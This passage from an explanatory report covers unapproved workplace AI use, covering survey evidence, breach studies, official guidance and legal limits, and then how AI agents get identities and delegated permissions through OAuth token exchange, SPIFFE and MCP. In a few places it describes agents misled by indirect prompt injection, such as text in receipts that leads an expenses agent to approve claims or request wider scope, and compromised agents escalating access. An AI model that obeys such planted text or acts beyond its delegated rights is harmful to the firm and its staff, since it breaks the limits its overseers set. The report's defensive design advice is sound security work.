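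The role of unclear rules is harder to judge. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives thought their organisation's AI policies were very clear, while 57% of workers found them unclear, hard to find or non-existent. This is compatible with the 6% figure, because a worker can know that new software needs approval without knowing whether the rule covers a free chatbot or which data it allows. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that the NCSC attributes unapproved AI use to unclear policies, overly restrictive policies and inadequate approved tools.

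Slow purchasing also contributes to unapproved use. In *The Real, Significant Threat of Shadow AI* (Communications of the ACM), Doug Ross of the consultancy Capgemini says that new tools keep appearing while firms are still reviewing one. The article also cites a survey in which 35% of employees paid for their own generative AI tools at work, which suggests that the approved tools were missing or noticeably worse.

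Embarrassment is a less discussed reason for hiding AI use. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* mentions people who regard AI as cheating or don't want to seem lazy or less capable. Better software wouldn't help, because these employees are hiding their AI use from colleagues as much as from the security team. They may also hide it when surveyed.

### What the surveys and network records counted

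The main measurements differ in whom they covered and what they counted:

| Source | Who or what it covered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, October 2025 | 2,003 UK employees | Use of unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% ever; 51% every week |
| Okta, March 2026 | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries | Ever using an AI tool for work "without explicit approval" from IT or security | 52%; 24% regularly |
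| Okta, March 2026 | 292 executives in the same countries | Confidence in their organisation's visibility into AI tools in use | 90% confident |
| Verizon, 2025 data | Employees' work devices | Opening any AI platform at least once every 15 days | 45% |
| Akamai, LayerX data | Browsers at LayerX's customers | Writing a prompt to any AI tool | 18% weekly; 30% monthly |

Microsoft's survey is the larger of the two. Censuswide, a research company, ran it and included at least 500 people from large businesses and 500 from the public sector. But Microsoft's announcement doesn't give the wording of the question, and its headline is ambiguous. If the 51% who use unapproved tools weekly are a share of all employees, most people who have ever tried one now use one weekly. If they are a share of the 71% who have ever tried one, the weekly share of all employees is 0.51 × 0.71, or about 36%.

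Either figure is well above LayerX's 18%, which counts approved and unapproved tools together. The populations differ, and LayerX's figure covers only prompts its software could detect. An employee who uses a chatbot on her own phone would appear in Microsoft's survey but not in LayerX's records. People who join online survey panels may also be more interested in new technology than average. Still, a gap this wide is a reason not to treat 51% as a measurement of AI use on office computers.

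Okta's 52% is a share of AI users, not of all staff, because everyone in its worker sample had worked with AI in the previous three months. It would also count someone who had tried a chatbot once in a firm with no policy, so the 24% who use unapproved tools regularly are a better guide to routine use.

Okta's published questions don't support its conclusion that leaders "vastly underestimate" shadow AI. Okta bases this on the contrast between the 52% and the executives' 90%, but it asked executives how confident they were in their visibility of AI tools, not how much unapproved use they thought there was. An executive whose security team logs every visit to ChatGPT could be confident and correct while half the staff use it without approval. Okta also recruited the two groups separately, so the executives weren't necessarily describing the workers' employers.

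The country comparisons are weaker still. Okta reports unapproved use at 67% in the United States, 55% in the UK and 31% in France. About 10% of respondents came from France, or about 49 workers if both groups had the same mix of countries. Even with random sampling, the margin of error on the French figure would be about 13 percentage points either way. The difference between France and the United States is probably real, but smaller differences may not be.

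Verizon's figures don't depend on employees remembering or admitting what they did. The share of employees who regularly used AI on work devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, while the share of users who reached AI platforms through non-corporate accounts fell from 72% to 67%. If regular users choose accounts in the same way as other users, these figures suggest that about 30% of employees (0.45 × 0.67) regularly used AI on a work device through a non-corporate account, up from 11% the year before. Unmanaged use would then have nearly tripled even though its share of all use fell.

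Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) says the 45% includes all regular AI use on corporate devices, "authorized or not". Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), instead describes the figure as employee use of unapproved "shadow AI".

Recorded violations are also rising. Shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in Verizon's data-loss records, after its share grew fourfold in a year. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports that the security company Netskope found an average of 223 incidents a month per organisation in which users sent sensitive data to AI apps. Each incident broke a policy, but outsiders did not necessarily misuse the data.

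### What IBM's breach studies can show

The most quoted figures on harm come from a yearly study that the Ponemon Institute conducts and IBM sponsors. It includes only organisations that have suffered a data breach. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), researchers asked 600 of them, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Of these, 20% said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure. The question didn't cover whether shadow AI caused the breach, but IBM wrote in its key findings that the 20% had suffered a breach "due to" such incidents.

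The figure for 2026 was 43%, but published accounts disagree about what it is a percentage of. ComplexDiscovery gives it as a share of the sample, or about 259 of the 602 organisations. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls it a share of security incidents, and *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (Callahan, 2026) calls it a share of all security breaches. ComplexDiscovery's reading is the most plausible, because the 20% for 2025 came from a question about each organisation's experience. On that reading, 43% of the breached organisations surveyed reported at least one incident involving shadow AI, which doesn't mean that shadow AI played a part in 43% of all breaches worldwide.

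The study also can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, since that would require a comparison with organisations that had no breach. IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* describes a Check Point survey of a wider group, 1,042 security and IT professionals, but it doesn't fill the gap because the survey counts unauthorised AI use itself as a category of incident, at 41%. By that standard, the accountant causes an incident by pasting the email, even if nobody else ever reads it.

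The rise from 20% to 43% probably reflects a real increase, because Verizon's records also show AI use growing sharply over a similar period. More thorough checking doesn't obviously explain the rise, since the reported share of organisations running regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. However, IBM studies different organisations each year, and staff and managers may have become quicker to blame AI when something goes wrong.

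The $670,000 from the 2025 report is the difference between the average cost of a breach at organisations with high levels of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those with little or none ($4.07 million). Kessem (2025), in *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, an article on IBM's website, wrongly says that a high level of shadow AI added $670,000 to the global average. The global average was $4.44 million, only $300,000 below the average for the high group. IBM also found that breaches involving a shadow AI incident cost $4.63 million, about $200,000 more than the global average. In 2026 that gap was $400,000 ($5.39 million compared with $4.99 million).

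None of these differences shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Breaches also cost $740,000 more at organisations with very complex security systems than at those with simple ones. A sprawling company may well have complicated systems, a lot of unapproved AI and expensive breaches. IBM looked at each factor separately, so adding the two differences could count much of the same money twice. The costs are also estimates based on interviews, and IBM says its sampling method doesn't allow margins of error.

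Most of these companies sell products that address the problem they measured. Microsoft sells workplace AI, and the head of its UK business says in its announcement that "only enterprise-grade AI" offers what employees want with the privacy and security employers need. Okta recommends its own tool for finding unapproved agents, Akamai now owns LayerX, and IBM sells security and governance software. The numbers may still be accurate, but the sponsors have a reason to prefer broad questions and alarming headlines. The NCSC cited Microsoft's 71% as a sign that shadow AI is widespread, so its warning relies partly on a vendor-funded survey.

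## What organisations are told to do about unapproved AI use

### The NCSC's advice of September 2026

In its blog post of 7 September 2026, the NCSC tells organisations to reduce shadow AI but not to expect to eliminate it. It advises them to find out why staff use these tools, offer secure alternatives, and build a culture in which people can talk openly about security. This advice doesn't depend much on whether 71% of staff use unapproved tools or only half that many. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* quotes the post at length, but its headline refers to a "crackdown", which doesn't describe any of these measures.

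The NCSC argues that staff will keep adopting new services if security policies get in the way of their work, and that cheaper AI will reinforce the trend. According to Infosecurity Magazine, David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He wants them to discuss with staff which tools they would like and to set clear limits on AI use. The NCSC accepts that people naturally use the service they know from home, and asks them to think about which one they are using before they share data, rather than to stop using AI.

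Most of this advice goes back to the NCSC's *Shadow IT* guidance of July 2023, which covers everything from personal cloud storage to smart doorbells. The NCSC concluded that staff rarely mean harm and usually just can't do a task with the approved tools. It also told organisations not to blame or punish them, because colleagues who see someone punished will hide their own workarounds. The argument is sensible, but the guidance contains no measurements to support it.

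The 2023 text gives more specific advice. An organisation should avoid needless restrictions, such as banning all sharing of cloud files with outsiders, and should give staff a quick, simple way to request new tools. For unusual requests, the NCSC suggests giving controlled access early and tightening the controls as needed. If staff have already put company data into an unapproved service, the organisation can move the data to a supported one. The main addition in 2026 is a warning that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an AI agent gains whatever data and privileges the agent has.

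### Finding out what staff use

The New Zealand government's *How to manage shadow cloud in your organisation* sets out similar advice as a series of steps. An organisation finds the cloud services in use, sorts them, assesses the most important ones, and then decides whether to stop, replace or keep each. It also lists the approved services where staff can find them and keeps checking for new ones. The steps are for cloud services in general, but they need little adapting for AI because most AI tools are cloud services.

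No single record shows all the AI tools that staff use:

| Where to look | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| DNS logs | Which sites each device looked up, and when | What people typed, and which account they used |
| Web proxy | Full web addresses and the size of uploads, and the content if the proxy decrypts traffic | Devices that connect some other way |
| App permissions in the firm's email and file accounts | Which outside tools can read mail, calendars or files, and who let them in | Tools that nobody has connected to a company account |
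| Expense claims and card statements | Paid subscriptions | Free tools, and those that staff pay for themselves |
| Anonymous survey | Tools on personal devices, and why people use them | Whatever people won't admit |

DNS is the system that translates a website's name into its numerical address. If the accountant opens a chatbot on her work computer, the firm's DNS log can record the look-up, but the entry is the same whether she logs in with a company account or her own. A new AI feature in software the firm already uses may not appear as a new site at all. DNS logs also include look-ups that web pages trigger for advertising and other services nobody chose to use, so they can overstate use. Bradford, in *The SME That Discovered 247 Unauthorized Cloud Services in One Week*, describes an IT manager who was confident that everything went through the proper purchasing channels until Bradford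 turned on DNS monitoring. This is a consultant's anecdote, and a firm with a long list of domains still has to investigate them.

The audit of app permissions is probably the most urgent check, because it finds tools with continuing access to company data. An administrator can revoke a tool's OAuth token the same day, although this doesn't retrieve any data the tool has already copied. If the firm keeps an agent found this way, the agent also belongs in the register of agent identities that the next section covers.

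Of these methods, only a survey can find AI use on personal phones, and its wording matters. In *Your policy is why they went around you*, Heaton (2026), who advises businesses on technology, suggests asking "what are you using, and what does it save you" and treating the answers as a list of requirements for the approved tool. Heaton adds that a small firm can ask everyone in an afternoon.

A single search can miss unapproved services. The New Zealand government's *Identify shadow cloud in your organisation* recommends automated monitoring because people who normally use a service outside the network occasionally use it inside, where it can be detected. Repeated checks also catch services that staff have quietly started using again after the organisation stopped them.

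### Sorting the tools and writing the rules

The next step is to sort the tools by the data they handle. The same chatbot may be harmless for rewording a public job advertisement but unacceptable for a disciplinary letter. Heaton recommends a short list of things that must never go into any AI tool: customers' personal data, anything under a confidentiality agreement, credentials and unpublished financial figures. The list is easy to remember but too strict for an approved tool that summarises customer emails, so a firm with such a tool needs separate rules for it.

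NCSC-IE gives the example of a department of about 500 staff that introduces a browser-based assistant. Staff may submit public information, working drafts and other non-sensitive material. They may not submit case files, personal data, classified information or anything covered by a confidentiality undertaking. Staff complete training before they get access, and a small group tries the assistant for four weeks before everyone else.

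Hong Kong's privacy commissioner (PCPD) published a fuller checklist for such policies in March 2025, which its *Fostering AI Security* (2025) summarises. Under the checklist, a policy should name the permitted tools, who may use them, on which devices and for what purposes. It should also cover what staff may do with the output, how long they may store it, and how to report incidents such as pasting in personal data by mistake. *AI in the workplace beware of data leaks*, from the Dutch law firm Ploum, adds a procedure for employees who are unsure, such as asking a manager or the IT staff first.

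The firm can then decide about each tool. Suppose its search finds three things on the accountant's computer. A browser extension that reads every page she opens, including payroll, is a clear case for blocking. A free translation tool can stay if she uses it only for public text. She also uses a personal chatbot account to summarise suppliers' emails. The work is legitimate and the data isn't public, so the firm should replace that account with an approved one. If the review takes months, she'll probably keep using her own account. The NCSC suggests early, controlled access, which would help here. For example, her team could try the new tool on low-risk emails.

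The law firm CMS warns in *Shadow AI* (2026) that a policy alone is unlikely to affect the amount of shadow AI. It says employers also need to train staff and decide how to identify and deal with breaches.

### What data-loss prevention software can see in a prompt

Data-loss prevention software can check a prompt before it leaves the firm. It may run on the accountant's computer, on a proxy that decrypts web traffic, or in her browser, where it can read the text box. It compares the text with a set of rules, then warns her, blocks the prompt or records the event.

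The simplest rules look for patterns. A payment card number usually has 16 digits, and the last digit is calculated from the others, so the software can rule out about nine in ten random 16-digit numbers. Another method stores fingerprints of the firm's own records, such as its customer list, and looks for extracts from them. The software can also read a sensitivity label that someone has attached to a file.

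These methods work well when the accountant pastes in a payroll table by mistake, but badly when only the meaning of the text reveals the secret. "We're buying our largest competitor on Thursday" contains no number or label to detect, and a fingerprint won't match a confidential report that she has paraphrased. If she copies text out of a labelled file, the label often isn't copied with it. The software needs text recognition to read a screenshot. A classifier based on meaning can catch more, but, like the email filters described earlier, it will also flag more harmless prompts.

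Some data never passes through a place where the software could check it. If the accountant connects an outside agent to her mailbox, the emails go directly from the mail provider's servers to the agent's provider. Software on her laptop can detect, at most, that she approved the connection. It also can't detect what she types into her own phone.

An approved service can have its own controls. NCSC-IE's example department restricts the types and sensitivity levels of files that staff can upload, where the product allows it. For accidents, a warning that names the approved tool may work better than a silent block, because it shows staff where they can finish the job.

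### What a business account changes

CMS points out that when the accountant uses a consumer account, her employer is still responsible under UK and EU law for the personal data she enters, even though it has no contract with the provider. Without a contract, the employer has no right to give the provider instructions.

With a business account, the employer is the customer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that the UK has kept in similar form, the provider then normally becomes a "processor", which may use the personal data only on the employer's documented instructions and must delete or return it when the service ends. The contract can also specify where the provider stores the data, for how long, and how quickly it must report a security incident. CMS adds that if the tool turns out to infringe someone's copyright and the terms include no adequate indemnity,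 the employer may have to bear the cost.

The licence also brings practical controls. DNV recommends single sign-on, where staff log in with their company identity, so that the firm can cut off anyone who leaves. The department in NCSC-IE's example checks every month that the setting keeping its data out of model training is still on, in case an update has reset it.

With a business account, the provider still receives every prompt, and the contract mostly gives the employer rights if something goes wrong. A business account also doesn't guarantee that the use is lawful. In February 2025, Amsterdam stopped a pilot of Microsoft Copilot after a Dutch government privacy assessment found that organisations couldn't use it compliantly for the time being, according to *Municipalities reconsider deployment of Microsoft Copilot* (2025) by VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities. VNG told its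 members to decide deliberately whether the risks outweighed the benefits.

### The dispute over bans

The best argument for blocking is that nobody can reliably take back what staff have disclosed, so an organisation that holds sensitive records, such as children's care files, can hardly wait for its culture to improve. NL Times' *Eindhoven officials expose resident data on public AI websites* reports that in autumn 2025 the Dutch city examined 30 days of uploads to public AI sites, including ChatGPT, and found CVs, internal reports and documents produced under the Youth Act. The city couldn't establish how much had leaked in total. According to Lintermans, who describes the case on a marketing website, it blocked the public sites, allowed only Copilot in its own secured environment, and asked OpenAI to delete the files.

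Gartner, a research and advisory firm, made a broader case for blocking in December 2025, when it told security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future" (Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). An AI browser has a built-in agent that can read pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's worries, including indirect prompt injection, passwords given to phishing sites, and agents that book the wrong flights. Gartner also foresaw employees telling the browser to complete their security training for them. Models have since become much better at resisting injection, but that doesn't prevent employees from using the browser to complete their training.

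Opponents say that bans drive AI use out of sight. DNV argues that an employee who moves to a personal phone leaves no company logs for investigators to examine after a leak. The New Zealand government's *Actively manage shadow cloud in your organisation* warns that being too strict, for example by cutting off a service without first talking to the people who use it, has much the same effect as doing nothing. According to Fidanci & Esin Partners' *The Turkish DPA Published A Guideline On The Use Of Generative AI* (2026), the Turkish data protection authority also prefers guidance and awareness to prohibition, though its guideline isn't binding.

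The evidence on either side is thin. DNV says bans "have not stopped adoption" and cites an MIT study in which only 40% of companies had bought an official LLM subscription, while workers at over 90% reported regular use of personal AI tools. But a company without a subscription hasn't necessarily banned anything, and the 90% is a share of companies, so it could be high even if few people at each used such tools. *Shadow AI* (Durbin, 2025) cites a survey in which 46% of knowledge workers said they would not give up AI if their employer banned it. The survey measured stated intentions rather than behaviour, and more than half of the workers did not say they would keep using AI.

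The evidence that supplying an approved tool works is no better. In Verizon's records, the share of AI users on non-corporate accounts fell only slightly in a year, but this average doesn't separate companies that supplied a tool from those that didn't. Mondaq's *Shadow AI* attributes to the NCSC the view that staff are much less likely to turn to shadow AI where the culture is open, but it gives no figures either. Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of unapproved use before and after a ban or the introduction of an approved tool. Such a measurement wouldn't be hard to make. NCSC-IE's example department checks every month whether staff are moving to the approved assistant, and Eindhoven could repeat its 30-day sample.

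Until someone does, firms can judge a block by how easily staff could replace the blocked tool. The accountant can photograph her screen and upload the picture to a chatbot on her phone, so blocking the chatbot's website may achieve little. An AI browser or email agent is useful mainly because it can get into company systems. If the firm refuses it that access and those systems also reject personal devices, her phone is a poor substitute. Blocking is therefore likely to work better against agents than against chat tools. This also removes much of the apparent conflict between Gartner and the NCSC, since Chismon objects to relying on blocks for every possible tool. A firm can block AI browsers and still provide a good chatbot.

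### No-blame rules and the duty to report

The advice not to punish staff is hard to combine with some of the other guidance. Simon B of the NCSC says organisations shouldn't reprimand people when they discover shadow IT. Hong Kong's commissioner recommends that a policy specify the possible consequences of breaking it, and Ploum lists warnings, extra training and, in severe cases, dismissal. A firm could follow both by promising not to punish anything staff disclose before a set date, and afterwards limiting sanctions to people who knowingly put prohibited data into an unapproved tool when an approved one was available.

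The firm can't promise that a confession will have no consequences. In the Netherlands, an employee who processes personal data in a chatbot against company policy may cause what legally counts as a data breach, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Under the GDPR, an employer must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless it is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* describes a reported case in which a medical practice employee entered patients' medical data into a chatbot. The Dutch regulator had counted dozens of AI-related reports by late 2025, according to NL Times' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns of rising AI chatbot data leaks*. Some of the rise in reports may come from employers learning that they have to report breaches.

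### How closely an employer may watch

Every method of finding unapproved AI use except an anonymous survey involves some monitoring of staff, and prompts can be very personal. An employee may ask the firm's assistant about a diagnosis or how to complain about a manager. In the UK and the EU, an employer that records prompts needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, has to tell staff, and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely a good basis, because employees can't easily refuse.

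An employer that bans private use of its systems still faces limits on how it monitors employees. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company whose rules prohibited private use had read an employee's private messages on a work messaging account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of his right to private life because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined matters such as whether he had known in advance how far the monitoring would go and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

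In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Dutch works councils have a similar right. US rules are generally looser. New York, for example, requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

The purpose for which data is collected also limits how it can be used later. The Dutch regulator told the transport company Arriva that it couldn't use safety cameras for structural monitoring or to assess employees' performance, according to the law firm Linklaters. A manager who used a security log of prompts to rank staff by productivity would probably meet the same objection.

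NCSC-IE's example department logs the user's identity, the time, the prompt and answer, and references to any uploaded files. That is the most useful record after a leak and also the most intrusive. A firm could instead record only site names and upload sizes for everyone, and let a few named people read content after a specific alert, but it would lose some ability to reconstruct what happened. Either way, before it starts collecting logs, the firm needs to decide who can read them and when to delete them.

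### A legal team and its transcription service

Suppose a finance clerk at the accountant's firm notices a monthly charge for a transcription service on a lawyer's expenses. The IT department checks app permissions and finds that four of the firm's six in-house lawyers have connected the service to their calendars. The service joins every meeting automatically.

The IT department revokes the transcriber's calendar permissions, removes it from meetings already scheduled, and talks to the head of the legal team that day. The transcriber joins calls from its maker's servers, so data-loss prevention software on the lawyers' laptops wouldn't have caught it. Blocking the service's website first would be a mistake, because the transcriber would keep recording while the lawyers lost access to their transcripts.

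Together they sort the recordings. Most are routine calls about contracts. One is a grievance interview in which an employee discussed her health, and several are calls with outside lawyers about a court case. Those calls may be privileged, meaning the firm could normally keep them from its opponent. The lawyers have to work out whether using an outside transcriber puts that protection at risk, because it depends on the country and the service's terms. Nobody deletes anything until they have checked whether the court case requires the firm to preserve it.

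Meanwhile, the firm's data protection officer looks at the grievance interview. Health information has gone to a company the firm has no contract with, so the officer treats this as a possible breach and records when the firm found out, because the 72-hour reporting period may already have started.

The lawyers explain that they can't take good notes while giving advice. The firm's software can transcribe meetings, but the IT department had switched that feature off, and the lawyers' request to turn it on had gone unanswered for three months. The firm doesn't discipline them, because that would teach other departments to keep quiet.

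The firm decides to replace the service. The IT department checks where the meeting software's maker stores transcripts, how long it keeps them, whether it trains on them and which other companies receive them. It then turns the feature on for contract calls, provided the host starts it by hand and tells everyone present. A person takes notes in grievance interviews and privileged calls. The lawyers move the transcripts they need into the firm's own files, ask the old service to delete the rest and confirm the deletion in writing, and close their accounts. The firm blocks the website only after these steps are complete.

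The firm also tells the sales and personnel departments what it found and offers them the same replacement, since they have long meetings too. A month later the IT department checks the permissions and expenses again. If one of the lawyers has gone back to the old service, the first thing to ask is what the new one does badly. For example, it may be unable to cope with calls in Polish.

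## How an AI agent proves its identity and gets permission to act

Suppose the accountant's firm authorises an agent to check and approve staff expense claims. The agent needs access to the expenses system, so the firm has to decide whose name it uses there and how much it may do. A single login settles most of this for a human employee, but for an agent it helps to keep four things separate.

Identification is the agent's name, such as "expenses-agent", which must differ from the name of every other agent and person. Authentication proves that a program using that name is that agent. Authorisation determines what the agent may do, such as approve claims up to £200. Delegation records whose authority the agent is using and how much of it that person has granted. An agent can prove that it is the expenses agent and still have no right to approve a claim, for instance because the person who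 asked it to has no such right.

### Three ways to connect the agent

The quickest way for an accountant to give an AI agent access is to share her own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes this as a common pattern. It adds that an agent running on someone's laptop under their user account can impersonate them in the same way. In both cases, the agent can do whatever the user can do, which for the accountant includes opening the payroll file.

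Alternatively, the IT department can create a service account (a login that belongs to a program) and let the agent use it for everyone's requests. The account needs enough rights to serve its most senior user. Unless the agent's own software prevents it, an intern's request runs with those rights too, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

The third arrangement, which the official guidance favours, gives the agent its own identity and lets it act for a named person by delegation. The difference is easy to see in the log after someone, or something, approves claim 4821:

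| Arrangement | What the log records | What it leaves open | Whose rights limit the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The accountant approved claim 4821 | Whether she or the agent did it | Only hers |
| Shared service account | The service account approved claim 4821 | Who asked, and which agent acted if several share the account | Only the account's |
| Own identity with delegation | The expenses agent approved claim 4821 for the accountant | Why the agent did it | Both, if the expenses system checks both |

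FedScoop's opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* adds that when an agent uses a borrowed login, the log can't show whether the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

The arrangements also differ in how the firm stops the agent. If the agent has the accountant's password, the firm has to change it and end her sessions. Disabling a service account stops the agent for everybody, along with any other program that uses the account. With delegation, the firm can withdraw one person's grant to one agent and leave everything else running.

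### A delegated request step by step

OAuth 2.0 is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may access your account. The app receives a token, so it never needs your password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to swap one token for another. It dates from January 2020, well before firms had LLM agents, but it suits these agents.

The exchange involves the accountant, the agent, the expenses service and the firm's authorisation server, which is the login system that issues tokens.

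1. The accountant logs in at the authorisation server and agrees that the agent may act for her. The server gives the agent's software a token that represents her.
2. When the agent needs the expenses service, it sends the authorisation server an exchange request. The request contains the accountant's token (the subject token), the agent's own token (the actor token), the name of the service and the permissions the agent wants.
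3. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that this agent may act for this user. The accountant's token can include an entry called `may_act` that names the agent, or the server can apply the firm's own policy. It can also grant fewer permissions than the agent asked for.
4. The server issues a new token, which the agent sends to the expenses service with each request.
5. The expenses service checks the token and decides whether to carry out the request.

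The new token might contain this:

```
{
  "iss":   "firm-login-server",
  "sub":   "accountant",
  "act":   { "sub": "expenses-agent" },
  "aud":   "expenses-service",
  "scope": "claims:read claims:approve",
  "iat":   1796461200,
  "exp":   1796461500
}
```

The subject (`sub`) is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor (`act`) is the agent. The audience (`aud`) is the only service that should accept the token. The last two lines give the times, in seconds, when the token was issued and when it expires, which is five minutes later.

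The expenses service first checks the authorisation server's digital signature, which would not match if anyone had altered the token. It then checks the issuer, the audience, the expiry time and the scope. These checks show that the token can be used to approve claims in general. The service still has to use the firm's own rules to decide whether the accountant may approve claim 4821.

The same standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token has no `act` entry. Token Protocol Explorer, a demonstration site, describes such a token as indistinguishable from one the user obtained herself. A firm that sets up token exchange this way can't tell from its log whether the user or the agent acted, just as if the agent had logged in with the user's password.

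A short token lifetime matters because a service that verifies the signature itself usually doesn't check with the authorisation server whether the token has been withdrawn. If the firm cuts the agent off one minute after issue, a five-minute token still works for another four minutes. A two-hour job needs 24 such tokens, and the server can refuse at each exchange. With an eight-hour token, the agent of someone dismissed in the morning could keep working until the evening.

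### The intersection of three sets of rights

The expenses service should allow an action only if the user's rights, the agent's rights and the task all permit it:

effective permission = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope

If the rights are spending limits, the lowest one applies. Suppose the accountant can approve claims up to £1,000 from anyone except directors. The agent can approve claims only up to £200, but from anyone, because the finance director uses it too. The accountant asks it to deal with the sales team's October claims.

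| Action | Accountant's rights | Agent's rights | Task's scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a salesperson's £80 October claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Approve a salesperson's £600 October claim | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Approve the sales director's £80 October claim | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Approve an £80 claim from marketing | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Open the payroll file | Yes | No | No | Refused |

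The agent could do everything here except approve the sales director's claim if it used the accountant's login. A service account with the agent's rights would let it approve both that claim and the one from marketing.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners doesn't include this rule, but it would have prevented two problems the guidance describes: the deleted firewall logs and the calendar bot that could read everyone's meetings. The privilege-drop rule in effect narrows the intersection to rights also held by whoever wrote the text the agent has just read.

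Most firms forbid people to approve their own claims. If the expenses service checks only that the claimant isn't the program that pressed "approve", the accountant can get round this by asking the agent to approve hers. The service also has to check that the claimant isn't the token's subject, which here is the accountant. The firm may also want to limit the total an agent can approve in one task. If the sales team has filed 40 claims, a deceived agent could approve up to £8,000 without any single claim exceeding £200.

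Ordinary OAuth scopes are also too coarse, because `claims:approve` doesn't specify a team or a month. NIST mentions an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which can describe the permission in more detail. That description has to come from the accountant's request, before the agent opens any receipts. Otherwise, text in a receipt could lead the agent to ask for a wider scope, and the limit on the task would be useless if the server granted it.

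Some agents, such as one that runs on a nightly schedule, act without a user. Only their own permissions and their assigned task limit what they can do, so both need to be narrow. The firm should also name a person responsible for each of these agents.

The rule also applies to one item at a time. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. A single hotel bill may be harmless, but twelve from the same small town could reveal which company the firm is about to buy.

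### SPIFFE: an identity without a stored password

The agent needs its own token before it can make the exchange request. It can get one by presenting a password or API key stored beside its code, but NIST says such secrets often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives a workload, meaning a running program, an identity after checking what the program is, so the program doesn't need a stored secret. Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE and its implementation, SPIRE, as one way to identify and authenticate agents.

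A SPIRE server issues the firm's identities, and a helper program runs on each machine. The helper first proves which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. When the expenses agent starts, it requests an identity from the helper. The helper uses the operating system to identify the program, its account and its container, and compares these details with entries an administrator has registered. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate containing its name. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

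The agent can use the certificate to authenticate to the authorisation server and for mutual TLS. TLS is the encryption used by secure websites, and in the mutual version both sides present certificates.

Proof of identity establishes which program is running. For ordinary software, that is most of what a firm needs to know, because the same code generally does the same things. An LLM agent's behaviour also depends on its context, so it may follow a stranger's instructions even when its code is unmodified. The joint guidance recommends that agents prove they are running expected and unmodified code, which would expose a tampered program but not an agent deceived by such instructions.

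One running program may also serve 50 employees under a single SPIFFE identity, so the firm still needs delegation to record which employee made a request. SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, proposed to NIST that firms tie an agent's identity to the environment it runs in and to its storage and network access. Booth and colleagues left open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. Giving each agent a permanent name and each run a new number would probably meet investigators' needs.

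### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. A tool's owner provides access through an MCP server, and the agent's software connects to that server as a client. According to Booth and colleagues, MCP authorises agents mainly through OAuth and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, a tidied-up version of OAuth 2.0.

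Suppose the expenses system has an MCP server. If a client connects without a token, the server rejects the request and returns the location of the right authorisation server. The client sends the accountant there to log in and consent, and requests a token that names this MCP server as its audience. The MCP server must reject any token with a different audience, and must not forward the accountant's token to another service, such as the firm's bank. To use the bank, it must get a separate token, for instance by token exchange. Forwarding would work only if the bank accepted tokens meant for other services, and then any service that received her token could use it at the bank.

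Authorisation is optional in MCP, and a server on the user's computer normally takes its credentials from that computer's settings. A product that "supports MCP" may therefore perform all these checks or none. MCP also has a feature called elicitation, for asking the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that it could be used to ask for the user's password, although requesting sensitive information this way goes against the protocol's guidance.

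### What the joint guidance and NIST ask for

The joint guidance tells developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. It also recommends a trusted registry that ties each identity to approved roles. Systems should deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry, and someone should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison would catch unregistered agents, as well as entries for agents that are no longer run but whose keys may still work.

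The agencies want credentials to expire when the job is complete, and high-impact actions to require a credential issued at the time of the action. They also want a central policy service to check identity and permission at each request. In one of their scenarios, a customer-support agent relies on earlier permission decisions and never rechecks them. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then use account-management functions and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

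Checking each request centrally slows agents down, because every action has to wait for the policy service. If that service fails, the agents either stop or carry on unchecked. The agencies generally prefer systems that fail safely, so a firm following their advice should expect its agents to stop.

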